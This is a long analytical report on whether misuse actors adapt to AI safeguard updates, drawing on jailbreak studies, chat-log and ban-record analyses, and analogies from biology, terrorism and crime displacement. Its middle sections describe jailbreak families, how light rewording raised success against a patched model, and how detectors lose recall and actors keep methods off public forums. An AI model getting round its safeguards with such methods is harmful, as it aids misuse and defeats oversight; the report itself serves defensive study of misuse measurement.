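Research on amateur investors shows how much departures can matter. Investors who have traded for longer do better on average, which could mean that practice helps or that bad investors quit. *Learning by Trading* (Seru, Shumway and Stoffman, 2010) examined nine years of trading records from a large sample of individual investors in Finland. It tracked how long each investor kept trading, how well their trades performed and how strongly they showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell winning shares too early and hold on to losing ones.

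Some investors improved with experience, while others found they had little ability and stopped trading. Seru and colleagues count both as learning and attribute a substantial part of it to the investors who stopped. They conclude that earlier studies significantly overestimated how quickly investors improve because those studies ignored these departures. In this report, an investor who stops trading has exited, and the resulting rise in average performance is selection.

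Foreign exchange traders may not improve at all. Hayley and Marsh (2016), in *What do retail FX traders learn?*, studied 95,617 customers of an online trading platform from January 2010 to June 2012, using daily records of each person's trades and profits. After a bad day, traders were more likely to quit, and those who continued traded less often and in smaller amounts. These reactions were strongest among novices.

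Hayley and Marsh then tested whether performance improved with experience after allowing for differences between traders and for who quit. Some improvement should remain if traders learned by practice, but not if they only discovered how good they already were. Performance instead became slightly worse. A trader with 100 days of active trading was 5.8% less likely to have a winning month than a complete novice. Hayley and Marsh suggest that some traders read too much into lucky successes and became overconfident.

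Quitting is also common among day traders, who buy and sell the same share within a day. *Learning fast or slow* used every transaction on the Taiwan stock market from 1992 to 2006 and found that more than 75% of day traders quit within two years, and that poor performers were more likely to quit. If misuse actors quit at a similar rate, a provider should expect the average skill of those who remain to rise even if nobody learns.

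The share of the rise that comes from selection evidently depends on the setting, so a provider cannot use a figure from trading to predict its own. The traders were also much easier to study than misuse actors. Hayley and Marsh's data identified each customer by a unique code, and the platform knew exactly how much money each had made or lost. Hayley and Marsh still needed a statistical model of who quits to correct for departures. A provider would need one too, even though some of the people who leave it have moved to another company.

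### The fluctuation test

In 1943, the biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück ran an experiment whose outcomes helped distinguish selection from a response to a threat, without a history of any individual. They exposed the bacterium *E. coli* to a virus that kills it, and most of the bacteria died but a few survived. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, describe the two hypotheses that Luria and Delbrück compared. Contact with the virus might have caused a few bacteria to become resistant, or a few might already have been resistant because of earlier random mutations, and the virus killed the rest. The first hypothesis resembles misuse actors who disguise their requests in response to an update, and the second resembles actors who had always disguised them.

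Either process could produce an average of ten survivors if resistance arose at the right rate, and nobody knew the rate in advance, so the average could not be used to tell the two processes apart. Luria and Delbrück therefore grew many small cultures separately, each from a few bacteria, then exposed them all to the virus and looked at how much the number of survivors varied from one culture to another.

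If the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving, independently of the others. The number of survivors then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (roughly, the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the number of survivors depends heavily on when each mutation occurred, because resistant bacteria have resistant descendants. A mutation eight generations before the virus arrives leaves 256 resistant bacteria, while one two generations before leaves four. Most cultures then have few survivors or none, and an occasional "jackpot" culture has hundreds.

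Invented results for ten cultures show the difference:

| Source of resistance | Survivors in each culture | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by the virus | 12, 8, 9, 11, 7, 13, 10, 14, 6, 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Present beforehand | 0, 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 95, 1, 0 | 10 | 893 |

The real results looked like the second row. Greenspan and Kukan report variances of 40.8 to 3,498 among separate cultures. In each of three experiments, Luria and Delbrück also took ten samples from a single large culture. The variances were only 15, 27 and 3.8, so errors in sampling and counting could not account for the large differences between separate cultures. *Criticality in the Luria-Delbrück model with an arbitrary mutation rate* (Pan, Lin and Amir, 2024) explains that the high ratio of variance to mean was the key result because it ruled out the hypothesis that the virus caused the resistance.

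Luria and Delbrück's experiments did not rule out a mixture of earlier mutations and resistance caused by the virus. *Luria-Delbrück, revisited* (Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the two largest experiments, which had 100 and 87 cultures. It compared three models: all resistance came from earlier mutations, the virus caused all of it, or both contributed. The method penalised the combined model for its extra flexibility. The data clearly contradicted the model in which the virus caused all resistance, but the other two did about equally well. Neither fitted one of the experiments well, so something else may have affected its results.

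A small induced effect is hard to detect because the jackpots cause much more variation than it does. Suppose the virus also made an average of five more bacteria resistant in every culture in the second row of the table. The mean would rise from 10 to 15, but the variance would rise only from about 893 to 898. A provider that found a similar pattern among misuse actors could reject the claim that they had all adapted after the update, but could not conclude that none of them had.

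Biologists still use the test alongside other evidence. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* used it to check whether mutants that could grow under starvation had arisen before the starvation began. Two other methods had already suggested that they had, and the large differences between cultures supported this.

### Why shared methods defeat the test

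The test needs separate populations because a jackpot is visible only when a mutant's descendants stay together. If Luria and Delbrück had mixed all their cultures in one flask before adding the virus, every sample would have contained about the same share of resistant bacteria. The variance would have been low, as it was in the samples from the single large culture, even though the resistance already existed by then.

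A provider's nearest equivalent to a set of cultures might be 40 fraud rings whose members talk only to each other. If only a few rings had used disguises before an update, later successes should be concentrated in those rings. If people in all the rings responded to the update independently, the successes should be spread more evenly.

This comparison fails when misuse actors share methods across rings. If members of all 40 rings picked up a disguise from the same forum before the update, every ring will have a similar number of successes afterwards. The low variance then makes it look as if people responded to the update, although they were already using the disguise.

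Sharing within a ring can cause the opposite mistake. One member may find a way around the new classifier the day after the update and tell the others, which produces a cluster of successes that looks like a jackpot. The provider would conclude that the ring had used the method before the update, when one member learned it afterward and the others copied him.

Bacteria can also acquire resistance from outside, and Greenspan and Kukan point out that the 1943 study did not address this. They add that about half of bacteria have CRISPR, a defence against viruses that would have made the results harder to interpret. The strain Luria and Delbrück used had no working CRISPR, presumably by chance, and they carefully limited their conclusion to the bacterium and virus they had tested. A provider has much less reason to assume that its misuse actors work in isolation, since one actor may be able to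 send another a method in a single message.

Fraud rings also differ in size. Suppose 20 rings have 10 members and another 20 have 190, and every member has a 10% chance of finding a way around the update. The average ring has 10 successes, but the variance is about 90, because the large rings average 19 and the small ones average 1. A provider that ignored ring size would mistake this variance for strong evidence of pre-existing disguises, though nobody had used one before the update. It could compare rings of similar size, but differences in skill between rings would also inflate the variance and would be harder to measure.

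Luria and Delbrück could count surviving bacteria because each one grew into a visible colony. After a classifier update, the survivors are the requests that got through, and the provider's count of blocks doesn't include them. To run anything like a fluctuation test, the provider would have to find those requests in stored conversations and work out which group sent each one.

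## What chat logs and ban records show over time

Chat logs include the requests that got through, which a count of blocks leaves out. Most researchers can't access providers' own logs because of privacy restrictions, so many use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Its users agreed to let researchers record and publish what they typed in return for free access to the models.

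### Toxicity and complexity in 2.2 million conversations

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined WildChat with five other collections, about 2.2 million conversations in all. They wanted to know how elaborate jailbreaks are and whether they are becoming more so. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer it would otherwise refuse.)

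Software scored the messages for toxicity from 0 to 1. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's side and the model's side scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's side did. They treated all other conversations as normal. This gave 36,288 successes, 73,941 failures and about 2.1 million normal conversations. They then sampled 103,981 conversations, taking up to 10,000 of each class from each collection, so at most 30,000 came from WildChat. They measured the complexity of the text in twelve ways, such as its length, the variety of its vocabulary and how far a compression program could shrink it.

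To compare two groups of messages, they used a statistic called Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

Here $X$ is the score of a message drawn at random from one group and $Y$ is the score of a message drawn at random from the other. Delta runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means neither group tends to score higher. Creo and colleagues treated absolute values below 0.15 as negligible. Only three of the 36 comparisons between the three classes exceeded that threshold. The largest delta was 0.20, for the difference in length between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations.

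Creo and colleagues used only WildChat to study trends over time, since most of the other collections had no dates or covered only short periods. The complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly level. The toxicity of the model's replies fell in June 2023 ($\delta = -0.217$) and stayed lower, apart from a small rise in the last month. They attribute the fall to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity while safeguards improve, and that this contradicts the common picture of an escalating arms race.

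However, much misuse contains no toxic language. A polite request for malware, presented as homework, counts as normal even if the model writes the malware, and a conversation in which a customer swears at the model probably counts as a failed jailbreak. Creo and colleagues reasonably defined jailbreaks by a conversation's content, because intent is hard to measure in such data. But this definition misses disguised requests, which are one of the most obvious ways to adapt.

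Suppose 100 people send crude requests in May, and 60 of them switch to polite disguises in June. The toxic class in June then contains only the 40 who changed nothing. Their messages are as long and varied as before, so jailbreaks appear no more complex, because everyone who adapted has left the class. The disguise world in the earlier example of four worlds with 270 blocks would look just as stable.

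A large shift of this kind should lower the average toxicity of users' messages. Creo and colleagues found an average difference over time close to zero ($\delta = -0.04$), but the standard deviation was 0.18. Because rises and falls cancel in an average, user toxicity may still have changed in some months by nearly as much as the toxicity of replies did in June 2023.

Some direct evidence suggests that toxicity labels miss a good deal. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) examines how people revise their requests for stories in a later WildChat release of 4.8 million conversations. It reports many sexually explicit prompts even in the part labelled non-toxic. Explicit fiction is not always misuse, and Creo and colleagues did their own scoring, so their error rate may differ. But software that misses explicit prompts is unlikely to do better with disguised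 ones.

Complexity is also a poor measure of adaptation, since the fraudster's request for a "customer notice" is no more complex than his earlier one for deceptive emails.

Creo and colleagues found larger differences between conversations from the 2023 and 2024 editions of DEF CON, an annual hacker conference where visitors were invited to attack AI models, than between any other two collections. Delta was −0.45 for length and 0.39 for compression. They took this as a sign that jailbreakers and ordinary users are alike, since two samples of the same population differed more than different populations did. But this is also the study's only comparison of one community of attackers a year apart, and the attackers' text had changed. The organisers may have set different tasks in the second year, so the change does not prove adaptation, but it fits poorly with the idea that attackers do not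 change their methods.

### Why a null result is weak evidence

A finding of no change is evidence against adaptation only to the extent that the study would have detected adaptation had it occurred. If 14% of a month's toxic prompts, spread evenly over the range of lengths, became longer than every prompt of the month before and the rest did not change, Cliff's delta for length would be 0.14, which Creo and colleagues would call negligible. If one misuse actor in a hundred made such a change, delta would be about 0.01, but a provider worried about biological weapons has good reason to care about that one actor.

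Bayes' rule shows how little such a result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a reader gives even odds that misuse actors adapted during some period. Suppose also that a study would report stability 97% of the time if nobody had adapted, and 90% of the time if they had, because its measure mostly misses disguise. After a report of stability, the probability that they adapted is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.5}{0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.97 \times 0.5} \approx 0.48$$

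If a measure would rarely reveal adaptation, a report that finds none should lower a reader's estimate that actors adapted only from 50% to 48%. If the measure would reveal adaptation in four cases out of five, the same report should lower the estimate to 17%. Creo and colleagues don't estimate how often their measures would detect a known change of tactics, so it's unclear which case their result resembles. Given the evidence about toxicity labels, it is probably closer to the first.

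The sample matters as much as the measure. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published. Someone planning a serious crime has an obvious reason to avoid it, so even a perfect measure would mostly describe curious or careless users.

Creo and colleagues acknowledge that their data can only reflect jailbreaks that users attempted during the study period, and that researchers might develop more sophisticated ones that laypeople then copy. They call the situation "a fragile equilibrium" and argue that academics should be careful about publishing new attacks. That warning describes how an arms race could start, so it is hard to reconcile with a firm claim that none exists.

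A study can also miss adaptation by looking at one conversation at a time. Deshmukh and colleagues linked each story prompt to the earlier prompt it most resembled. Of the matches they found, 94.2% were in a different conversation, so a search for rewording within single conversations would have missed nearly all of these revisions. Most of the users were writing fiction, but a misuse actor whose conversation has ended in a refusal has at least as much reason to open a new one.

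After linking prompts across conversations, researchers have to decide who wrote them. WildChat identifies users by hashed IP addresses, and Deshmukh and colleagues often found near-identical prompts under different addresses. They merged these addresses because they considered one person on several networks the simpler explanation, but they noted that different people might have taken a prompt from the same Discord group or forum. In a study of misuse, this choice would determine whether the data show one persistent actor or several actors who learned a method from each other.

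### Prompts that people share

Forums make some of this copying visible. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and websites and in open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mainly from users' tags. Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. One Discord account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly carried them over from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

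The prompts grew longer during the year, and their average length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI introduced versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. The earliest family of jailbreaks, which relied on simple role-play, averaged 426 tokens (words or pieces of words). A more elaborate family that appeared a month later averaged 934. The early family stopped spreading after October, and Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's continued patching may be the reason.

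The timing of the peaks suggests adaptation but doesn't prove it. There was no peak in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. From September, websites that collect prompts replaced Reddit and Discord as the main place for sharing and supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks, so the autumn peaks may partly reflect a change in who was sharing prompts. Longer prompts also didn't clearly work better. The correlation between length and success was 0.156, too weak to distinguish from chance in the sample.

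The comments people posted alongside the prompts are more revealing. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the posts and found that the people sharing it had explicitly asked others to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection. This process evidence shows that they took the provider's monitoring into account, but not that they became more secretive after a particular safeguard update.

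Shen and colleagues also asked three dated versions of GPT-3.5 questions on forbidden topics, with and without the jailbreaks. The table gives the share of questions the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Main families of jailbreaks | Other jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

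The November version had become resistant to known jailbreaks, and even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with one. It had not become more cautious in general, since it answered plain questions about as often as the March version had. But when Shen and colleagues used software to lightly reword the jailbreak prompts, average success for the main families rose from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and success for the best single prompt rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Such small changes would barely affect most measures of complexity, although they make a large difference to what an actor gets.

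The same prompts were replayed on each version, so the table shows how the November update affected people who didn't change their prompts. It can't show whether jailbreakers adapted to the update, and the collection of shared prompts ended a month later.

The table also makes the June 2023 fall in toxic replies harder to explain, because GPT-3.5's June version was barely better at resisting jailbreaks than the March version. The update may have made the model's language milder without making it refuse more often, or WildChat's users may have begun to ask for different things. Creo and colleagues' explanation, that the model had improved, remains plausible, but less toxic language does not necessarily mean less successful misuse.

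The two studies also disagree about the length of users' prompts. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks were 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts and growing, while Creo and colleagues found small differences and no growth. One likely reason is that Shen and colleagues studied prompts that users had presented as jailbreaks, whereas Creo and colleagues studied messages that scored as toxic. If so, those messages are rather different from what readers would think of as "jailbreak attempts".

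Newer tests support the finding that old methods become less effective. *JailMeter* (2026) covers 11 jailbreak methods and 12 models from the Llama and GPT families, and the methods generally succeeded less often on newer models. Success rates were also low on some smaller models, but often because those models could not follow the complicated instructions and gave useless answers. A low success rate can therefore result from a model's limited ability, not only from its safeguards.

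*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that searches Reddit, Discord, GitHub, Twitter/X and security forums for new jailbreaks. Between January and May 2025, the software found 198 distinct prompts, 43% of them from Discord. The researchers tried these in 71 different forms on nine commercial models. About 2% of the trials succeeded, with rates from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Only 16.9% of the forms worked meaningfully on more than one family of models. An actor who moves to another provider may therefore have to change method too, in which case displacement and rewording would occur together.

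Forum monitoring can help a provider find methods that don't show up in its block counts. If its staff find a new method on Discord, they can test whether the classifier misses it. They may also learn roughly when the method became public, which helps establish whether it came before or after an update.

Gasmi and colleagues did not measure change over time. They designed the system to retest each prompt after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days but had not yet done so, and they describe their results as cross-sectional, or drawn from a single period. Their comparison of older and newer models shows how the models differ, since all nine received the same 198 prompts. They also left out private and non-English channels, where they think more sophisticated methods may circulate. If misuse actors respond to monitoring by moving to private channels, as some people in Shen and colleagues' data tried to do,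 public forums will become quieter even though attempts continue.

Public discussion can also decline for more ordinary reasons. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a large Reddit forum between December 2022 and November 2025. The share of posts about basic use and adoption, a broad group that includes discussions of jailbreaking, shrank over that period. They treat a topic's frequency as a sign of what users consider worth posting about, and people post less about things that no longer seem new. They also note that some discussions, such as those about programming, may have moved to specialised forums. Jailbreakers already had such a forum in 2023, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which gained 12,800 members in its first six months, according to Shen and colleagues.

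### Change over time that researchers partly assumed

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. The researchers trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month dataset from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Attackers could not have learned to avoid this detector, because the researchers built it after 2023. They also assume that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not try to get around it. The owner of a live classifier that lost recall like this might conclude that misuse actors had learned to avoid it, even if they had not.

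The rise comes from changes in which jailbreaks the dataset contains, and those changes are partly simulated. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on whether a prompt worked. Piet and colleagues took 76 prompts from it, along with the vote counts in 188 archived copies of the site. They then drew ten prompts for each day according to an assumed model of users. In this model, a novice chooses prompt $i$ with a probability proportional to its net votes $v_i$, and an experienced user chooses it with a probability proportional to how fast its votes are rising:

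$$P_{\text{novice}}(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j} \qquad P_{\text{experienced}}(i) = \frac{dv_i/dt}{\sum_j dv_j/dt}$$

Negative values count as zero, and each draw has an even chance of representing a novice or an experienced user.

The votes are real, but the simulation assumes that votes reflect use and that half of users are novices and half are experienced. Suppose prompt A has 300 net votes and gains one a day, while prompt B has 100 and gains nine a day. Novices choose in proportion to total votes, so they pick A 75% of the time. Experienced users choose in proportion to daily gains, so they pick it 10% of the time. A therefore makes up 42.5% of the simulated attacks. If nearly all real users were novices, the figure would be close to 75%, and the dataset would change more slowly as B became popular.

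Piet and colleagues also treated the day a prompt's votes peaked as the day it appeared, and ignored its earlier votes. An old prompt that became popular late therefore counts as a new one. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If that is right, any prompt from the site that entered the dataset in the autumn had already been public for months.

Most of the other 900 or so jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection and have real dates. They give better evidence that methods changed during 2023, although they are not independent of the earlier study. Piet and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks evolved because providers trained their models to resist the known ones. That may well have happened, and it would be adaptation to safeguards, but a detector could also miss more prompts each month because fashions changed or new users arrived with different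 habits.

Piet and colleagues retrained a second version of the detector every week on its own verdicts, and it missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks. This worked because the attacks in the dataset changed slowly. They also tested the retrained detector on two automated attack methods that the dataset did not include. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught only 10% from one method and 14% from the other. A misuse actor who responds to a detector could switch to an equally unfamiliar method, so a live detector might lose recall much faster than the dataset suggests.

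### The accounts that Anthropic banned

An advantage of ban records over public chat logs is that investigators have already judged the people in them to be misusing the service. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

This study includes only accounts that Anthropic's automated systems or investigators noticed and that the company banned. Each account also had to leave enough detail for the researchers to match its activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques. The 832 accounts are a subset of those that the company investigated and banned that year. An actor who divided a job among several accounts, with a few harmless-looking requests in each, might leave too little detail in any of them.

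Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and simple arithmetic shows that it could account for all of it. Suppose 1,000 risky accounts and 2,000 low-risk ones are active in each half-year. If 10% of both groups enter the study in the first half, the risky share is 100 out of 300, or 33%. If 25% of the risky accounts and still 10% of the others enter it in the second half, the share is 250 out of 450, or 56%, although the actors are the same. For the reported figures, the chance that a risky account enters the study, relative to that of a low-risk one, would have to rise by a factor of

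$$\frac{0.561 / 0.439}{0.335 / 0.665} \approx 2.5$$

That is a large improvement for six months, but it is possible for a company that is trying to find the riskiest accounts.

Guru and colleagues still see a real shift, because the actors' requests changed. Account discovery, or finding out what user accounts exist on a system, became 8.9% more common, and automated data theft 6.2% more common. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and developing malware and other tools fell by 12%. The techniques that increased imply that the actor is already inside a victim's network. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. This is some evidence against the idea that investigators had merely begun to document cases more thoroughly, which should have raised that number.

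The change in techniques is weaker support than it appears, because a detector that improves at recognising network intrusion will find more accounts that engage in it. Techniques used inside a network also carry a high weight in Anthropic's risk score, so the rise in the score and the change in techniques are partly the same observation. Guru and colleagues call the change subtle, and it is small compared with the rise in the share of risky accounts. This is possibly because many accounts had scored just below the boundary for medium risk, so a slight general increase in scores would have moved many of them across it.

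Even if the actors did turn to riskier work, the study cannot show that they were responding to a safeguard, because it does not compare behaviour before and after any particular update. Guru and colleagues attribute the shift to AI letting people carry out more dangerous operations without becoming more skilled. Better models or tools could have had that effect even if the safeguards had never changed. The study also reports that 84.4% of the actors used techniques for "defense evasion", which in the MITRE catalogue means hiding from a victim's security systems, so this figure does not show whether they were hiding from Anthropic's classifiers.

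The study also gives each account a single risk score, so it can't show whether an actor became riskier after being blocked, or after being banned and returning under another name.

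## Field studies of crime, terrorism, markets and content moderation

Ban records and chat logs cover only one service, so they don't show what an actor does after moving to another. Police, airport authorities and fisheries inspectors have similar gaps in their data, and researchers studying their work have often had to collect data that the enforcers lacked. Some counted other kinds of attack, or crimes in neighbouring streets. In Chile, two economists had undercover shoppers try to buy illegal fish.

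### Metal detectors and the attacks that replaced hijackings

Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) date the arrival of metal detectors in American airports to January 5, 1973. Landes reported in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that hijackings fell substantially between then and 1976. The detectors were a clear success if judged by hijackings alone.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to track each type of attack separately. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, and attacks on diplomats also fell. But kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside) increased.

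Enders and Sandler combined two statistical methods. Vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, which allows for links between them. Intervention analysis adds a variable that is 0 before a policy starts and 1 afterwards. A simple version for one type of attack is

$$x_t = a + b\,x_{t-1} + c\,D_t + e_t$$

where $x_t$ is the number of attacks in quarter $t$, $D_t$ is the policy variable, $e_t$ is chance, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers that the analyst estimates. The policy changes attacks by $c$ in its first quarter. Part of that change carries over into each later quarter, so the total effect gradually approaches $c/(1-b)$. If $c$ is −6 and $b$ is 0.5, attacks fall by 6 at first and eventually by 12. Someone who compared only the quarters just before and after the policy would miss half the effect.

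Counting only hijackings could overstate the benefit of the detectors. Suppose, using invented figures, that hijackings fall from 20 a quarter to 8, while hostage-takings on the ground rise from 10 to 16 and assassinations from 10 to 14. Hijackings have fallen by 60%, but attacks as a whole have fallen by only 5%, from 40 to 38. An analyst who looked only for attacks that increased would miss the fall in attacks on diplomats and so underestimate the benefit of the detectors.

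It is less certain how fully terrorists actually replaced hijackings with other attacks. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders describes "1-1 substitution" that did not show up in a count of hijackings. CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime policies, cites a meta-analysis that found about 6.8 more non-hijacking attacks per unit of time after airports tightened security. The site still rates the policy "Promising" because it judges the policy by its effect on hijackings.

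Even a count of all attacks can mislead if some do more harm than others. Enders and Sandler found that fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations in the long run. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that attackers who targeted people instead of buildings may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

The series could not show why the mix of attacks changed. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, reason that a rational terrorist will switch methods when one becomes harder or riskier, and describe their results as consistent with such switching. But the totals would look the same if some hijackers gave up and unrelated groups took up kidnapping for their own reasons.

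Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, reduced this problem by studying only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived, so newly formed groups could not account for any increase. Some other attacks, targets and weapons became more common, and others became less common. The mix could still have changed because some of the original groups became less active, even if no group changed its methods.

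Hijackers also faced changes other than metal detectors in the early 1970s. Landes found that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and that court sentences between 1972 and 1974 averaged almost 30 years. Fear of prison may have deterred some would-be hijackers more than the detectors did. The method does not show an effect for every policy, however. Enders and Sandler found that the Reagan administration's two anti-terrorism laws of 1984 and its 1986 raid on Libya had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

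### Crime next door

Criminologists define "displacement" more broadly than the definition given earlier. Their definition covers a burglar who changes his tools, hours or targets, as well as one who moves to another street. Critics of crime prevention often assume that most of the crime it stops reappears in one of these forms.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested that assumption by reviewing evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier to commit, for instance with better locks or street lighting. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 had some way to check for displacement, and these contained 574 observations. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in 27%, so at least 47% showed neither.

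Diffusion of benefits is a fall in crimes that a measure did not target. On the Kirkholt housing estate in England, extra protection for some houses reduced burglary across the whole estate, including at houses that received none. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that offenders often know about a new measure but not how far it extends. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, add that offenders may overestimate how much less rewarding a crime has become.

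Two reviewers independently judged whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The 26% is the share they judged consistent with displacement, not the chance that a new control will displace crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating the results as a general guide. The average evaluation supplied more than five observations, so a few unusual projects could have a large influence. A slight increase in burglary on the next street also counts the same as a burglary problem that moved there entirely.

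Bowers and Johnson proposed a measure of size, the weighted displacement quotient, in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (2003). It compares three places: a target area $A$ that receives the measure, a surrounding buffer $B$ to which offenders might move, and a control area $C$ that reflects the general trend. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it, the quotient is

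$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{B_1/C_1 - B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1 - A_0/C_0}$$

Suppose a town installs better locks in one neighbourhood, with these results:

| Area | Burglaries before | Burglaries after | Share of control before | Share of control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 200 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Buffer | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Control | 1,000 | 800 | | |

The buffer appears unaffected, since it had 100 burglaries in both periods. But burglary fell by 20% in the control area, so without displacement the buffer should have had about 80. The quotient is

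$$\frac{0.125 - 0.10}{0.10 - 0.20} = -0.25$$

The target area had 80 fewer burglaries than the trend predicted and the buffer had 20 more, so displacement cancelled a quarter of the gain. A quotient of −1 would mean displacement cancelled the entire gain. If there had instead been 60 burglaries in the buffer, the quotient would be +0.25, a sign of diffusion.

The quotient is meaningful only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control area. It also depends on the analyst's guess about where offenders would go. If they travelled beyond the buffer, the quotient would not count their crimes there. Offenders who moved into the control area would raise crime there, which would make the locks look more effective than they were.

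Guerette and Bowers found 13 studies with enough data to compare displacement to nearby places with the overall result. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing similarly reports that, across the wider research, displacement is the exception and, when it occurs, tends to be smaller than the gain from the intervention.

### Undercover shoppers in Chilean fish markets

Crime studies that rely on police records can miss offences that nobody reports. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) avoids this problem by measuring illegal sales directly. Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces, but many market vendors sell it anyway. Before inspections began in September 2015, about 43% of vendors in the comparison markets were selling hake.

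The vendors work in circuits, groups that move together between neighbourhood markets on fixed days of the week. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to receive visits from government inspectors. Vendors caught with illegal hake lost the fish and faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Inspectors visited 39 of the circuits on a regular timetable and the other 44 on varying days. The researchers also varied the number of visits per week, and ran a separate campaign in some areas asking consumers not to buy hake.

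To see how vendors responded, the researchers trained 29 people to pose as ordinary customers. Most were women between 40 and 50, like the typical shopper at these markets. They made about 900 visits to stalls during the ban and asked for hake even when they saw none on display. They did not know which markets the inspectors were targeting.

The shoppers found that vendors avoided fines in two ways. Some kept hake out of sight, often in a cooler behind the price board, and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed it had been frozen since August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors tended to be lenient about it. When Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak matched the shoppers' reports to the inspectors' records, they found that vendors who claimed to sell frozen fish were much less likely to be fined. Many of these vendors admitted to the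 shoppers that the fish was fresh.

Inspections reduced the share of stalls displaying fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points relative to the comparison markets. When the researchers also counted hidden and supposedly frozen hake, the reduction was 13.0 points, with a standard error of 8.9, so chance could plausibly explain it. An official who looked only at displays or fines would have been too confident that vendors were obeying the ban.

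The consumer campaign, by contrast, reduced displayed hake and all hake by almost the same amount (13.3 and 13.1 points). Vendors in areas with only the campaign did not hide or "freeze" any fish, presumably because these tricks fool inspectors but do not make customers more willing to buy.

### How vendors learned to avoid fines

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the vendors' choices with a simple model. A vendor who sells openly expects to earn $v - q\Omega$, where $v$ is the profit from hake, $q$ is the chance of an inspection as the vendor sees it, and $\Omega$ is the fine. Hiding the fish costs $c$ and avoids the fine with probability $g$, so a vendor who hides it expects to earn

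$$v - q\,\Omega\,(1-g) - c$$

Suppose the daily profit is \$15, the fine is \$200 and the vendor expects an inspection on one day in ten. Selling openly would lose \$5 a day on average. If hiding the sales costs \$3 a day and works half the time, hidden sales earn an average of \$2 a day. Each inspection makes the vendor expect more inspections, which discourages sales, but it can also reveal where inspectors fail to look. If more inspections raise the perceived chance of an inspection to 12% and the success rate of hiding to 60%, they also raise the expected profit from hidden sales to \$2.40 a day.

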